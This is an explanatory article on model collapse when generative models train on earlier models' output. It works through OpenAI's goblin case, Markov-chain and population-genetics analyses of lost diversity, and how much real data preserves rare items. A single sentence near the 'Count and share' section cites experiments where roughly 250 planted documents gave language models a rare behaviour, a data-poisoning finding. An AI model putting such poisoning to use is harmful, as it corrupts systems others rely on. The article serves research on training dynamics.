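# How models and their training data change when each generation is trained on the last

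## What passes from one generation of models to the next

Generative models learn the patterns in a large body of text, images or other data and then produce new examples of the same kind. ChatGPT runs on language models, and Stable Diffusion is an image model. Early language models learned mostly from human writing. Later ones learn partly from text that earlier models produced, so an error or tendency in one model can reappear in the next.

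Real data comes from the original source, such as human writing or photographs, and synthetic data comes from a model. A generation is one round of training a model and using it to produce data that can train the next. A lineage is a chain of models in which each one supplies training data or starting weights to the next. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) describes this cycle as an algorithm: fit a model to an original dataset, sample new items from the model, build the next training set with them, fit the next model, and repeat for a chosen number of rounds.

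### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents one case in detail. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, staff found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. They later traced the habit to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin".

The habit came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes those with high reward scores more likely. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, the reward for Nerdy style was higher for answers with creature words than for answers to the same problem without them. The words then became more common in answers without the Nerdy prompt too, by nearly the same proportion. Some of the model's answers were then used in supervised fine-tuning, further training on example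 answers, which strengthened the habit again. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and the wider investigation also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had a Nerdy setting.

OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so the faulty reward may have contributed to the increase along with the recycled answers. Because the company reports no comparison run without those answers, it is unknown how much of the increase came through the data.

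### Four routes into a successor's training

Web scraping is the least deliberate route, because developers collect pages and pictures in bulk, including whatever people have posted from earlier models. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) shows images from four older generators in LAION-5B, a dataset that developers used to train Stable Diffusion. By one vendor's count, reported in ITPro's *What is model collapse and why is it a risk*, about three quarters of 900,000 English web pages contained some AI writing. Scraped synthetic data often has no label, and it comes from many models.

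Developers also generate corpora on purpose. TinyStories, a set of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, contains 470 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Such corpora have since become far larger. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which describes an NVIDIA tool for producing synthetic data, cites a guide to generating trillions of tokens. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues used TinyStories as the starting corpus for a retraining loop, so the "real" data in that experiment were already model output.

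Distillation, now common, means training a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher, usually a stronger model. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, part of a course on the later stages of training, leading models need synthetic data to reach the frontier.

The remaining route is preference data, which records the answer a judge preferred from several. A model usually wrote the answers, and where developers use AI feedback, a model also judged them. A successor can therefore pick up an earlier model's judgement as well as its wording.

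A model can inherit a trait by these routes without being damaged. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) distinguishes the transfer of a trait in distillation from model collapse, which is progressive damage. The trait can be harmless, someone may have put it into the teacher from outside, and the transfer takes a single round. The paper leaves open whether traits last through many rounds of distillation.

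### Data and weights

A successor can also inherit weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that store what a model has learned. Gerstgrasser and colleagues started every generation from a newly initialised network, so earlier models could influence the fifth only through the text. Alemohammad and colleagues likewise trained each image model from scratch. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues instead fine-tuned an already trained language model in each round, using the previous round's text.

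Bertrand and colleagues went furthest by starting each model from its predecessor's weights. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) summarises their result as showing that such a chain need not collapse if the share of synthetic data is low enough. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that the result depends on a good first model and on each successor staying close to the one before. They also knew of no frontier model built by such repeated retraining. Their list covers major model families up to early 2025 and does not show what companies do between point releases.

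A developer can filter mentions of goblins out of a dataset, but this removes only part of the cause if the model's starting weights already make it likely to mention them. OpenAI did not disclose whether GPT-5.5 began from an earlier release's weights.

### Three rules for keeping data

Experiments differ most in what happens to old data when new data arrive. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, compare three rules. One of their experiments began with about 12,500 real examples of instructions and answers, and each model then produced about as many again. With those sizes, simple arithmetic gives the training set of the tenth model:

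| Rule | Treatment of earlier data | Examples in the tenth model's training set | Real examples among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | Developers discard it every generation | 12,500 | 0 |
| Accumulate | Developers keep and use all of it | 125,000 | 12,500 |
| Subsample | Developers keep all of it and train on a random sample of fixed size | 12,500 | about 1,250 |

Kazdan and colleagues consider replacement an unrealistic picture of the internet, since people don't delete the web after training a model. Under accumulation, the training set grows every round, and so does the computation needed to train on it. Subsampling, which they call accumulate-subsample, keeps the computation constant. The share of real data falls to a tenth under both accumulation and subsampling, but the accumulating model still trains on every real example, while the subsampling model trains on about one in ten.

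A loop is fully synthetic if no real data enter after the first generation, and mixed if some do. Alemohammad and colleagues divide mixed loops further, according to whether the same fixed set of real data returns each time or fresh real data arrive. Shumailov and colleagues cover many of these cases with one formula for the source of the next training set:

p(next) = α · p(new model) + β · p(previous training data) + γ · p(original data)

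The three shares α, β and γ add up to one. Setting α to one gives the fully synthetic loop under the replace rule.

Training a model only on synthetic data does not by itself make it collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that train on one another's output. In these networks, a model that learns only from another model's output stays stable if that other model draws only on stable sources. A model trained on the output of one fixed, well-grounded model is therefore in a different position from the tenth model in a chain where each is trained on the last.

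### Three sources of error

Retraining would change nothing if every model matched the distribution of its training data exactly and produced unlimited output. Shumailov and colleagues give three reasons why retraining does cause changes.

Models lose information from one generation to the next mainly because samples are finite. If a phrase occurs in one sentence out of 10,000 and a model writes 10,000 sentences, the chance that the phrase never appears is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. If it doesn't appear, then under the replace rule a successor that copies its data exactly loses the phrase permanently. The rare items in a distribution, called its tail, are the most likely to be lost this way.

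Limited model capacity is another source of error. Suppose the data form two separate clusters and the model can only fit a single bell curve. However much data it gets, the curve will cover the empty gap between the clusters, and some of its samples will land there. On its own, this error is introduced only in the first generation, because later models train on samples from a bell curve, which they can fit perfectly.

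Imperfect training also introduces error. The procedure that adjusts the weights is biased towards some solutions, and the objective may not be quite the right one. This error would remain even with unlimited data and a model of unlimited capacity.

Finite samples cause sampling drift, which is random change that differs from run to run. A model's capacity and training cause learner bias, which is systematic change. According to Shumailov and colleagues, these errors can offset or compound one another. For example, a more expressive model may correct for noise in its sample or learn the noise.

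The list leaves out the choices people make about output. Developers often set a generator to stay close to its most typical outputs, which look better and vary less, or they pick good outputs by hand. Alemohammad and colleagues treat this selection as a separate influence on the loop, with its own parameter. The goblins are another example, because GPT-5.5 learned the habit from fine-tuning examples that did contain it, as the result of a reward.

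### What counts as collapse

Shumailov and colleagues define model collapse as a degenerative process in which models' output pollutes the training data of their successors. Early in the process, the model loses information about the tail of the original distribution, and later it settles on a distribution that barely resembles the original, often with much less variety. Kazdan and colleagues use the term only for models that decline until they are useless, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in their theoretical work, only for error that grows to infinity. Schaeffer and colleagues manually reviewed 28 publications and found eight definitions, many of them never stated. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that there is still no general definition.

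In a hypothetical lineage of models, the test loss, which is the average error on real text the models have not seen, rises from 2.00 in the first generation to 2.20 in the second. It reaches 2.40 in the sixth and stays there.

| Definition of collapse | Has this lineage collapsed? |
|---|---|
| Any rise in average loss compared with training on real data alone | Yes, from the second generation |
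| A catastrophic rise in average loss | It depends on the threshold |
| Average loss that grows without bound | No, if the plateau lasts |
| Variety that shrinks towards zero | Unknown without measuring the outputs |
| A change in how loss falls as the dataset grows | Unknown without runs at other dataset sizes |
| Whole categories of real data that vanish or blur together | Unknown without checking each category |
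| Loss of rare real items | Unknown without a test on rare items |
| Output that the real source would never produce | Unknown without reading the outputs |

Even the first three verdicts need care. Authors often leave "catastrophic" undefined, and the choice of scale affects how bad an increase looks. A loss of 2.40 is 20% higher than a loss of 2.00, but the corresponding perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss and an equally common measure, is 49% higher. An apparent plateau can also mislead. Gerstgrasser and colleagues describe a loop in which the training set is purely synthetic and keeps growing, and the error grows with the logarithm of the number of generations. Over ten generations, that error could look like it has reached a plateau, but it has no upper limit.

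An average test loss can easily hide a model's decline on rare items. If these items make up 1% of the test and their loss doubles from 4 to 8, the average rises by only 0.04.

Researchers disagree about whether a decline that levels off counts as collapse. In an image experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, the distance between generated and real pictures doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They interpreted this as a failing loop, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same figure as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) uses the term "mitigated" disorder for the intermediate case, in which performance stops falling but stays below that of the first model. Shumailov and colleagues also saw their language models reach a plateau, but described the result as collapse because later models wrote text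 that the first would never have produced.

Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic or unbounded rise in average loss for future frontier models. They expect some rare data to be lost, though they cannot estimate how much, and think that scaling laws may change. They give more weight to studies whose conditions they consider realistic, above all accumulation, and three of the four authors also wrote papers on the benefits of accumulation. Their forecast concerns pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, on web-scale data. It does not apply to reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, the later stages in which the goblins arose. Its distinction between average loss and rare data is still useful, because a lineage can lose rare data without a catastrophic rise in average loss.

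The average error over many runs can also be a poor guide to a single run. The simplest loop fits a bell curve to n samples, draws n new samples from the fit, and repeats. After t generations, the expected squared error of the curve's centre is t/n times the original variance, which grows without limit. Yet in almost every run the curve narrows towards a point and its centre stops moving. The average grows because a few runs drift very far from the truth. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore defines collapse by the probability that a run ends up at least a given distance from the truth, on the grounds that a laboratory can afford only one lineage and never sees the average of many. Such a laboratory needs to predict what the tenth generation of its own training loop will be like, and to know how reliable that prediction is.

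## Writing one generation as a transition

A laboratory can forecast a training loop if it knows how each generation depends on the one before. The simplest case is a closed, or fully synthetic, loop, in which each model trains only on its predecessor's output. The next model then depends only on the current model and chance, which makes the process a Markov chain. Its states are the distributions a model might have learned, and its transition is the rule that gives the probabilities of the next generation's state given the current one.

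The state has to include everything that affects the next generation. If every model starts from fresh weights, the distribution the last model learned is enough. If a model inherits its predecessor's weights, the state includes those weights too. Under the accumulate rule, it also includes all the stored data. The calculations are easiest under the replace rule, with fresh weights and the same number of samples in every generation.

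### Sampling from a list of items

Suppose a model is only a list of items, such as words, with a probability for each. It generates n items at random according to those probabilities. Each item's frequency in this sample becomes its probability in the next model, so an item that appears 7 times in 1,000 gets a probability of 0.007. That model then generates n items for its successor, and so on.

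Population genetics, the study of how gene variants become more or less common, has used this rule for about a century and calls it the Wright-Fisher model. In biology, each member of a new generation copies its variant from a randomly chosen member of the last. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, shows that the two processes match exactly if the training examples are treated as the individuals. He credits the comparison to earlier work, including a 2012 paper by Crutchfield and Whalen that predates modern language models.

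With two words, A and B, and n = 2, the chain has three states: AA, BB and mixed (one of each). From the mixed state, the next sample is AA with probability 1/4, BB with probability 1/4 and mixed with probability 1/2. Once a sample is AA or BB, every later sample is the same. A chain that starts mixed is therefore still mixed after t generations with probability (1/2)^t.

A realistic n gives far too many states to list, but the expected diversity still has a simple formula. Diversity H is the probability that two independent draws from a distribution are different items. Suppose we draw twice from the new model. Its probabilities are the frequencies in its training sample, so each draw amounts to picking one of the n training examples. With probability 1/n, both draws pick the same example, and the items must match. Otherwise they pick two separate examples, which came independently from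 the previous model and so differ with that model's probability H. On average, one generation therefore multiplies diversity by (1 − 1/n), and after t generations:

expected H(t) = H(0) · (1 − 1/n)^t

With n = 1,000, diversity falls by 0.1% a generation and takes about 693 generations to halve. Gilestro's simulations matched the formula to within 0.5%.

Rare items disappear much sooner. The chance that an item with probability p is absent from all n draws is (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.001 and n = 1,000 this is 37%, the same as for the phrase found in one sentence out of 10,000, and the loss is again permanent. The diversity score barely changes when such an item is lost, because an item with p = 0.001 contributes one millionth to the sum of squared probabilities.

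The item's average frequency doesn't reveal the loss either, because copying is unbiased and the expected frequency stays at 0.001 in every generation. After ten generations, about 84% of lineages have lost the item, and in the other 16% it is on average about six times as common as it was at the start.

### States that the chain cannot leave

A state is absorbing if the chain can never leave it. In the list model, the absorbing states are those in which one item has a probability of one. From any other state, there is some chance that all n draws give the same item, so every lineage eventually reaches an absorbing state.

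In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) call this outcome total collapse. They study a simplified language model that keeps a separate list of next-word probabilities for each context (the preceding words). Their definition and proof concern a single context.

An item's probability of taking over equals its starting frequency, p, so the item that takes over need not be the most common one. This is because the item's expected frequency stays at p, while its actual frequency ends at either one or zero. A word that starts at 0.3 takes over in 30% of lineages, and a word that starts at 0.001 does so in one in 1,000.

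Seddik and colleagues also show that the expected time to total collapse is at least of order n generations and at most of order n². For 1,000 equally likely words and n = 1,000, their formulas give a range from 1,000 to about 998,000 generations, which is too wide to be very useful. In their simulations, with n between 10 and 400, the time appeared to grow roughly in proportion to n, so the lower limit is probably the better guide.

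Here n counts only the examples that follow one context. A corpus of billions of words may contain only ten examples of a given context, so Seddik and colleagues expect total collapse in that context to come fairly quickly. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, use the same sampling rule but conclude that forgetting is slow, because they look at the frequency of a word in the whole corpus, where n is enormous. Real language models fall somewhere between these two cases, because they share what they learn across similar contexts.

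*A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (Borkar, 2025) proves that if each model fits its sample exactly, a closed loop collapses to a single point for almost any kind of data, not just lists of words. A constant share of fresh real data, however small, leads to a stationary distribution instead.

### How long a rare item lasts

The chance of losing an item at the first step is (1 − p)^n, but a forecast for the tenth generation needs the chance of losing it at any step up to then. While an item is rare, each of its copies in one sample leads to a random number of copies in the next, with an average of one. This number closely follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of rare events. If q(t) is the chance that all descendants of one copy have disappeared by generation t, then:

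q(t + 1) = exp(q(t) − 1), starting from q(0) = 0

An item that starts with k copies disappears only if the descendants of all k do, so its chance of disappearing by generation t is q(t)^k. Suresh and colleagues use a version of this formula to prove that the time a word takes to disappear is roughly proportional to its count in the original corpus. A word with 50 copies in a large corpus has about a 38% chance of disappearing within 100 generations, and a word with one copy has almost the same chance of disappearing in the next generation.

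A laboratory may also want to know when the first of many items will disappear. This is harder, because the items compete for the same n places in the sample. Earlier exact formulas required a sum over every possible subset of the items, which for 100 items means about 10^30 terms. Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025), in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, avoid the sum by approximation. They replace the separate generations with continuous random motion and treat each item as if it moved independently of the others. A classical result by the mathematician William Feller then gives the chance that an item of initial probability p has disappeared by generation t:

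exp(−2np / t)

The chance that no item has disappeared by a given generation is the product, over all items, of one minus the item's chance of having disappeared by then. This first-extinction law implies that the expected time until the first loss is proportional to the sample size n.

Benati and colleagues tested the law on a list of 100 items, drawing a million samples in each generation. Over 1,000 simulated lineages, the first loss of an item came after 45.6 generations on average, compared with the 46.4 predicted by the law. They then trained a small neural network on sequences that moved among 30 states and repeatedly retrained it on 100,000 of its own predictions. Over 100 lineages, the first loss of a state came after 310.5 generations on average, and a statistical test found no difference between the observed times and the law. Sampling drift was therefore enough to explain the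 timing of the first loss in that setting.

The approximation is poor in the first few generations for an item with only a few copies. The following figures are for p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, so the item starts with one expected copy.

| Generation | Fall in expected diversity | Chance that the item has gone, calculated step by step | The same chance from the continuous formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 37% | 14% |
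| 2 | 0.2% | 53% | 37% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 73% | 67% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 84% | 82% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 98% | 98% |

The two methods give nearly the same results by the tenth generation, but a laboratory that plans only two or three generations should use the step-by-step calculation for its rarest items.

### A loop that fits a bell curve

Many features of data, such as the brightness of a picture, are continuous, so a list of separate items describes them badly. The usual simple model for these features is a loop that refits a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, in every generation. The state of the chain is then just the curve's mean and variance.

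The estimate of the variance is unbiased if the model divides the sum of squared deviations by n − 1 instead of n, which makes it correct on average. Suresh and colleagues write the transition exactly for this case:

new mean = old mean + a random step with variance (old variance / n)

new variance = old variance · χ²(n − 1) / (n − 1)

Here χ²(n − 1) is a chi-squared random number, the sum of the squares of n − 1 independent draws from a standard bell curve. Its average is n − 1, so the multiplier of the variance averages one, and the expected variance stays the same from generation to generation.

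Most lineages nevertheless lose variance, because equal percentage gains and losses don't cancel when they multiply. With n = 100, the multiplier typically differs from one by about 14%. A rise of 14% followed by a fall of 14% leaves 1.14 × 0.86 = 0.98 of the original variance, a loss of about 1% a generation. Averaging the logarithm of the multiplier is more exact, and puts the typical variance after 100 generations at about 0.36 of its starting value. Roughly a quarter of lineages still have more variance than they started with, some several times as much, and these keep the average at its original level.

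*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* simulated almost the same loop 10,000 times with n = 100, but fixed the mean at its true value and estimated only the variance. After 100 generations the variance had fallen below 5% of its original value in about 10% of the runs, and after 500 generations in more than 70%. By then the largest variance in any run was more than 10,000 times the original.

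The mean wanders because each model estimates it from samples centred on its predecessor's mean, so nothing pulls it back towards the original value. With n = 100, the first random step is typically a tenth of the original curve's standard deviation, and after 100 generations the root-mean-square distance from the starting point is one original standard deviation. The steps shrink along with the variance, so in most lineages the mean eventually settles, at a different value in every run.

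The bell curve never reaches an absorbing state, because its variance approaches zero but never equals it. In practice, though, a laboratory would see little difference between a tiny variance and none. According to Suresh and colleagues, the number of generations before the variance falls below any given small value grows roughly in proportion to n, much like the time to forget a word.

### How fast the sample must grow

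A larger n slows both kinds of loss, but no fixed n prevents them in the long run. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* works out how fast the sample would have to grow to keep the error within limits indefinitely. The simplest case is a bell curve whose variance is known to be one, so that each generation estimates only the mean. If the successive sample sizes are n(0), n(1), n(2) and so on, the expected squared error of the mean is:

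1/n(0) + 1/n(1) + 1/n(2) + …

With a constant sample size, this sum grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the sample grows in proportion to the generation number t, the sum still grows without limit, but very slowly. If the sample grows as t^(1+s), for any s above zero, the sum stays finite. The paper proves that this rate is enough for a broad class of models whose estimates have little or no bias.

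The same condition applies to the list of items. Each generation multiplies expected diversity by (1 − 1/n(t)), and the product of these factors stays above zero only if the sum of 1/n(t) over all generations is finite. But larger samples later cannot restore an item that an earlier sample missed. If the first synthetic sample has 1,000 draws, an item with probability 0.001 has a 37% chance of disappearing.

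The sample size has to grow faster across generations if the estimate is biased. Random errors partly cancel over many generations, but biased errors all push the model in the same direction. If the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the sample size n at generation t has to grow faster than t². If the bias doesn't shrink as the sample grows, no rate of growth is fast enough. In one simulation, *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* compared two estimates of a mean that had the same expected squared error at each step. The unbiased estimate used 100 of the 200 available samples. The biased one used all 200 but added a small constant offset, and it moved away from the true mean faster.

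For a loop that starts with 1,000 samples, simple arithmetic gives the sizes for rates just above the two thresholds:

| Growth of the sample | Generation 10 | Generation 100 |
|---|---|---|
| t^1.1, enough if the estimate is unbiased | about 12,600 | about 158,000 |
| t^2.1, enough if the bias shrinks as 1/√n | about 126,000 | about 15.8 million |

These rates guarantee that the error stays bounded over an unlimited number of generations. If a laboratory plans only ten generations, a large sample of fixed size can be enough, because the squared error of the mean is then only ten times that of the first model. Increasing the sample size also does not make later models better than the first. In the Gaussian case with a known variance, a later model's mean has at most a one-half chance of being closer to the truth than the first model's, however fast the sample grows.

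### When selection moves the average

The bell-curve loop assumes that a model's output is a fair sample of what it has learned. Image generators usually run with settings that favour some outputs over others, and this learner bias changes the transition. Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied this effect in Stable Diffusion in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*. They fine-tuned the model on a set of captioned images and had it generate a replacement for each image from the same caption. They then fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the replacements and repeated the process for six rounds. Because every round started from the same weights, changes passed from one generation to the next only through the images.

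Image quality began to decline in the third round on all four datasets. Of the settings, the guidance scale, which controls how closely the generator follows the caption, had the greatest effect. Pictures developed repetitive patterns and oversaturated colours at a high value of 7.5, while at a low value of 1.0 they became blurred and finally lost all structure. Quality declined most slowly at about 2.5 for Pokémon drawings and about 1.5 for photographs of faces.

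To explain this, Yoon and colleagues borrow the quantitative-trait model, which geneticists use for traits such as height that vary continuously. The trait here is the amount of fine detail in an image. Its variance has an inherited part and a part that arises afresh in each generation, and σ is the standard deviation of the fresh part. In each round, selection keeps only one portion of the distribution. Let a be the distance by which selection shifts the mean, measured in standard deviations, and let b be the fraction of the variance that remains after selection. The chain then behaves as follows:

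new variance = b · old variance + σ²

The variance settles at σ²/(1 − b), which is above zero, but the mean keeps moving in the same direction, in the long run by a · b · σ/√(1 − b) per round. If selection keeps the top 5% of a bell curve, a is about 2.06 and b about 0.14, so the mean rises by about 0.31σ per round. In the bell-curve loop without selection, the variance shrinks and the mean is equally likely to move up or down.

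Yoon and colleagues propose that the guidance scale has the same effect as selection, although nobody discarded any images in this experiment. In their simulation, they represented a scale of 7.5 by keeping the 5% of images with the most detail, and a scale of 1.0 by keeping the 30% with the least. For 2.5 they kept half, with a slight preference for more detail. The simulated averages then followed the measured ones closely over six rounds. The model therefore describes these three cases well, but the percentages do not come from a direct measurement of the scale's effect, so the model does not yet give a way to predict the effect of a new setting.

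### Networks that smooth and networks that sharpen

A neural network can add bias even when its developers choose neutral settings, because it doesn't copy the frequencies in its training sample exactly. Gilestro measured this bias by running small trained networks through the same loop as the Wright-Fisher model, on data whose true distribution he knew. The networks deviated from pure sampling drift in two opposite directions.

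The two networks that generated sequences smoothed the distribution, giving some probability to items they had never seen, and they collapsed more slowly than drift predicts. Gilestro reproduced the effect by adding a small "mutation" rate to the copying step. For example, if a model spreads 1% of its probability evenly over 1,000 possible items, an item missing from its training data has a probability of 0.00001 and about a 1% chance of reappearing in the next 1,000 samples. With this kind of smoothing, no loss is permanent, so the chain has no absorbing states.

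A drawback of smoothing is that the network also keeps producing items that the real source would not. Smoothing also makes the number of surviving items a misleading measure of quality, since a network can retain every item and still get the proportions badly wrong. For these networks, Gilestro instead used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is high when a model gives too little probability to things that are common in the real data.

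The image network, an autoencoder that generated handwritten digits, sharpened the distribution by concentrating probability on the most common kinds of output, and it collapsed faster than drift predicts. Gilestro sorted the digits into thirty kinds (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses), some of them rare. When each new network trained only on the previous one's images, the number of kinds fell to one within 15 generations, and the last network produced the same blurred shape every time. He ran this experiment only four times.

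Sharpening can do this without any sampling error. Suppose each model raises every probability to the power 1.1 and rescales the results to add up to one. If one item starts ten times as common as another, it is about 12.6 times as common after one generation and about 390 times after ten.

These results seem to conflict with the experiment by Benati and colleagues, whose network followed the drift law closely. But that network had only 30 states to learn and 100,000 samples per round, which may have left little room for bias. All of these networks were small, so we cannot yet assume that large language models smooth and large image models sharpen. A laboratory can check its own model by training it for one generation and comparing how often rare items appear in the output and in the training data. If they are rarer in the output, the drift formulas will overestimate how long they last.

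## Finding the equilibrium when real data keep arriving

If fresh real data arrive in every generation, items that a closed loop would lose for good can return, and the loop settles into a stationary distribution. Individual models keep changing, but the probability of finding the loop in any given state stays the same. For a laboratory, the important properties of this equilibrium are how much variety the models keep and how far each one is from the real data.

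### Where two draws come from

Suppose each training set contains n examples from the previous model and m fresh examples from the real source, and the new model again copies the frequencies in its training set. Gilestro gives a formula for the diversity at which this loop settles. It follows from asking which training examples two random draws from the new model came from. With n + m examples, there are (n + m)² equally likely ordered pairs:

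| Origin of the two draws | Number of pairs | Chance that the items differ |
|---|---|---|
| The same example twice | n + m | 0 |
| Two different inherited examples | n(n − 1) | H, the previous model's diversity |
| Two different fresh examples | m(m − 1) | H*, the source's diversity |
| One inherited and one fresh example | 2nm | H*, on average |

The last row holds because unbiased copying keeps each item's average frequency at its real value, so an inherited example matches a fresh one as often, on average, as two fresh examples match each other.

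At equilibrium, the expected diversity is the same before and after a generation:

(n + m)² · H = n(n − 1) · H + m(2n + m − 1) · H*

Solving for H gives Gilestro's formula:

H_eq = H* · m(2n + m − 1) / (n + 2nm + m²)

With n = 10,000, one fresh example per generation keeps about 67% of the source's diversity, ten keep 95%, and a hundred keep 99.5%. Gilestro's simulations agreed with the formula to within 0.5%. The formula gives only the equilibrium, which takes thousands of generations to reach with one fresh example among 10,000.

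Diversity rises smoothly with m but never quite reaches the source's level, so there is no threshold at which a loop becomes safe. Any recommended minimum amount of real data therefore depends on how much loss of diversity someone is willing to accept.

### Count and share

When m is much smaller than n, the formula simplifies to:

H_eq ≈ H* · 2m / (2m + 1)

The equilibrium depends on m, the number of fresh examples added each generation, but not on n, the size of the inherited sample. In each generation, drift removes about 1/n of the diversity, and the chance that at least one of two draws comes from a fresh example is about 2m/n. A larger inherited sample therefore dilutes the fresh data and slows drift by the same factor.

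| Inherited examples | Diversity kept with 10 fresh examples | Diversity kept with 1 fresh example per 100 inherited |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| 100,000 | 95.2% | 99.95% |
| 10,000,000 | 95.2% | 99.9995% |

In the middle column, the share of real data falls from about 1% to one in a million without affecting diversity. Conservation biologists similarly recommend one migrant per generation for small, isolated animal populations, whatever their size. Gilestro also sees the pattern in experiments where about 250 planted documents were enough to give a language model a rare behaviour. About the same number worked for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on twenty times as much data as the smallest.

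Gilestro's trained networks followed the formula less closely. Real data reduced collapse in all of them, but the benefit came more gradually. The image network, which had fallen to a single kind of digit when it trained only on generated images, kept all thirty kinds when about 10% of its data were real. In the list model, with 200 inherited examples, about 5% real data was enough to keep 95% of the diversity. Gilestro attributes the difference to the network's sharpening.

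### Why rare items need more

A loop can keep 95% of its diversity and still lose most of its rare items. By the same calculation as for a closed loop, an item with real frequency p has only a 63% chance of appearing among m = 1/p fresh examples. If an item occurs in one of every 10,000 real examples, each generation needs 10,000 fresh examples for a 63% chance of including it, and about 30,000 for a 95% chance.

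With only ten fresh examples per generation, the item arrives about once in 1,000 generations, and its few copies usually disappear soon after. When n is 10,000, the item is missing from about 99% of training sets at equilibrium, according to the same calculation that gave the survival times of rare items in a closed loop.

Gilestro treats 1/p as a minimum, because the next round of sampling can lose a copy that has just arrived. But inherited copies can also keep the item in the training set when no fresh copy arrives. With 10,000 fresh and 10,000 inherited examples, the item is in about 82% of training sets. With a million inherited examples, it is in nearly all of them, because a sample that large keeps a copy for many generations. Even then, the item's frequency typically differs from the real one by about 70%. So 1/p is a reasonable guide to the scale of the problem, but the exact requirement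 also depends on n.

A developer can reduce the amount of fresh data needed by choosing it deliberately. Gilestro divided 1,000 items into ten topics and tested the same amount of fresh data in two ways. Concentrating it on a single topic kept about half of that topic's rare items, while spreading it across all ten topics kept only 7% of the rare items.

### A correct average with unfaithful models

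Borkar studied a more general chain that includes the list model as a special case. In it, each training example comes from the real source with probability a and from the current model otherwise, and each new model fits its sample exactly.

Borkar proves that if a is above zero, the average of any stationary distribution of this chain equals the original data distribution. In one generation, the average changes as follows:

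new average = a · original data + (1 − a) · old average

Only the original data distribution stays the same under this rule.

The theorem does not guarantee that there is only one stationary distribution. Borkar illustrates this with concentric circles, which have the same centre but no points in common, so knowing the average does not tell us where the individual models are. For the simplest version of his chain, though, a short argument shows that the stationary distribution is unique. There is always some chance, however small, that every example in a training set is fresh, in which case the next model does not depend on earlier ones. This eventually happens in every lineage, so the starting point stops mattering. The argument fails if models also inherit weights, since a model can then depend on its predecessor even when all its data are fresh.

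Even when the average is correct, a single generation can also be far from it. Suppose the real data contain two equally common words, and the loop receives one fresh example per generation alongside a large inherited sample. By a standard result in population genetics, a word's frequency at equilibrium is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average is exactly 0.5, as Borkar's theorem implies, but only one model in five gives the word a frequency between 0.4 and 0.6.

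The same theory gives a more lopsided result for a less common word. A word with a real frequency of 10% would be below 1% in almost half of all generations and much too common in some of the others. More fresh data bring individual models closer to the average. For the two equally common words, the typical distance from 0.5 falls from 0.29 with one fresh example to 0.11 with ten and 0.035 with a hundred.

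Borkar calls this condition "degeneration", to distinguish it from collapse. The output is noisier than independent samples from the real source. Successive generations also resemble one another and tend to share the same errors, so pooling a few neighbouring generations removes less noise than one might expect.

### One real data point per generation

King's College London announced in *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) that one data point from the outside world could prevent model collapse "in all cases". Physicists at King's, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology and the International Centre for Theoretical Physics in Trieste carried out the study. Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi first released it as a preprint, *Lost in Retraining* (2025), and it appeared in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026 with Di Sarra as an additional author.

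The study covers exponential families, a class of statistical models with this form:

probability of s = exp(θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + …) / Z

Here s is a possible data point, and each φ is a quantity we can measure on it. Each θ is an adjustable weight, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Probability distributions over a list of items have this form, as do the bell curve and the Poisson distribution.

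Such a model is usually fitted by maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the training data most probable. The model's average of each φ then equals the average in its training data. These averages are therefore unbiased from one generation to the next, like the frequencies in the list model. If each φ has upper and lower limits, a closed loop ends in an absorbing state, where every data point has the same values of φ.

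Jangjoo and colleagues then add m data points from an outside source in every generation. For a large number of generated data points, they find the following equilibrium:

probability of θ = c · exp(−2m · D)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the outside source and a model with weights θ, and c makes the probabilities add up to one. In this study, "preventing" collapse means that a finite c exists. The loop then has a stationary distribution over many different models instead of ending in a single degenerate one. The number of generated data points does not appear in the formula, so one outside data point can prevent collapse in this sense however many generated ones there are.

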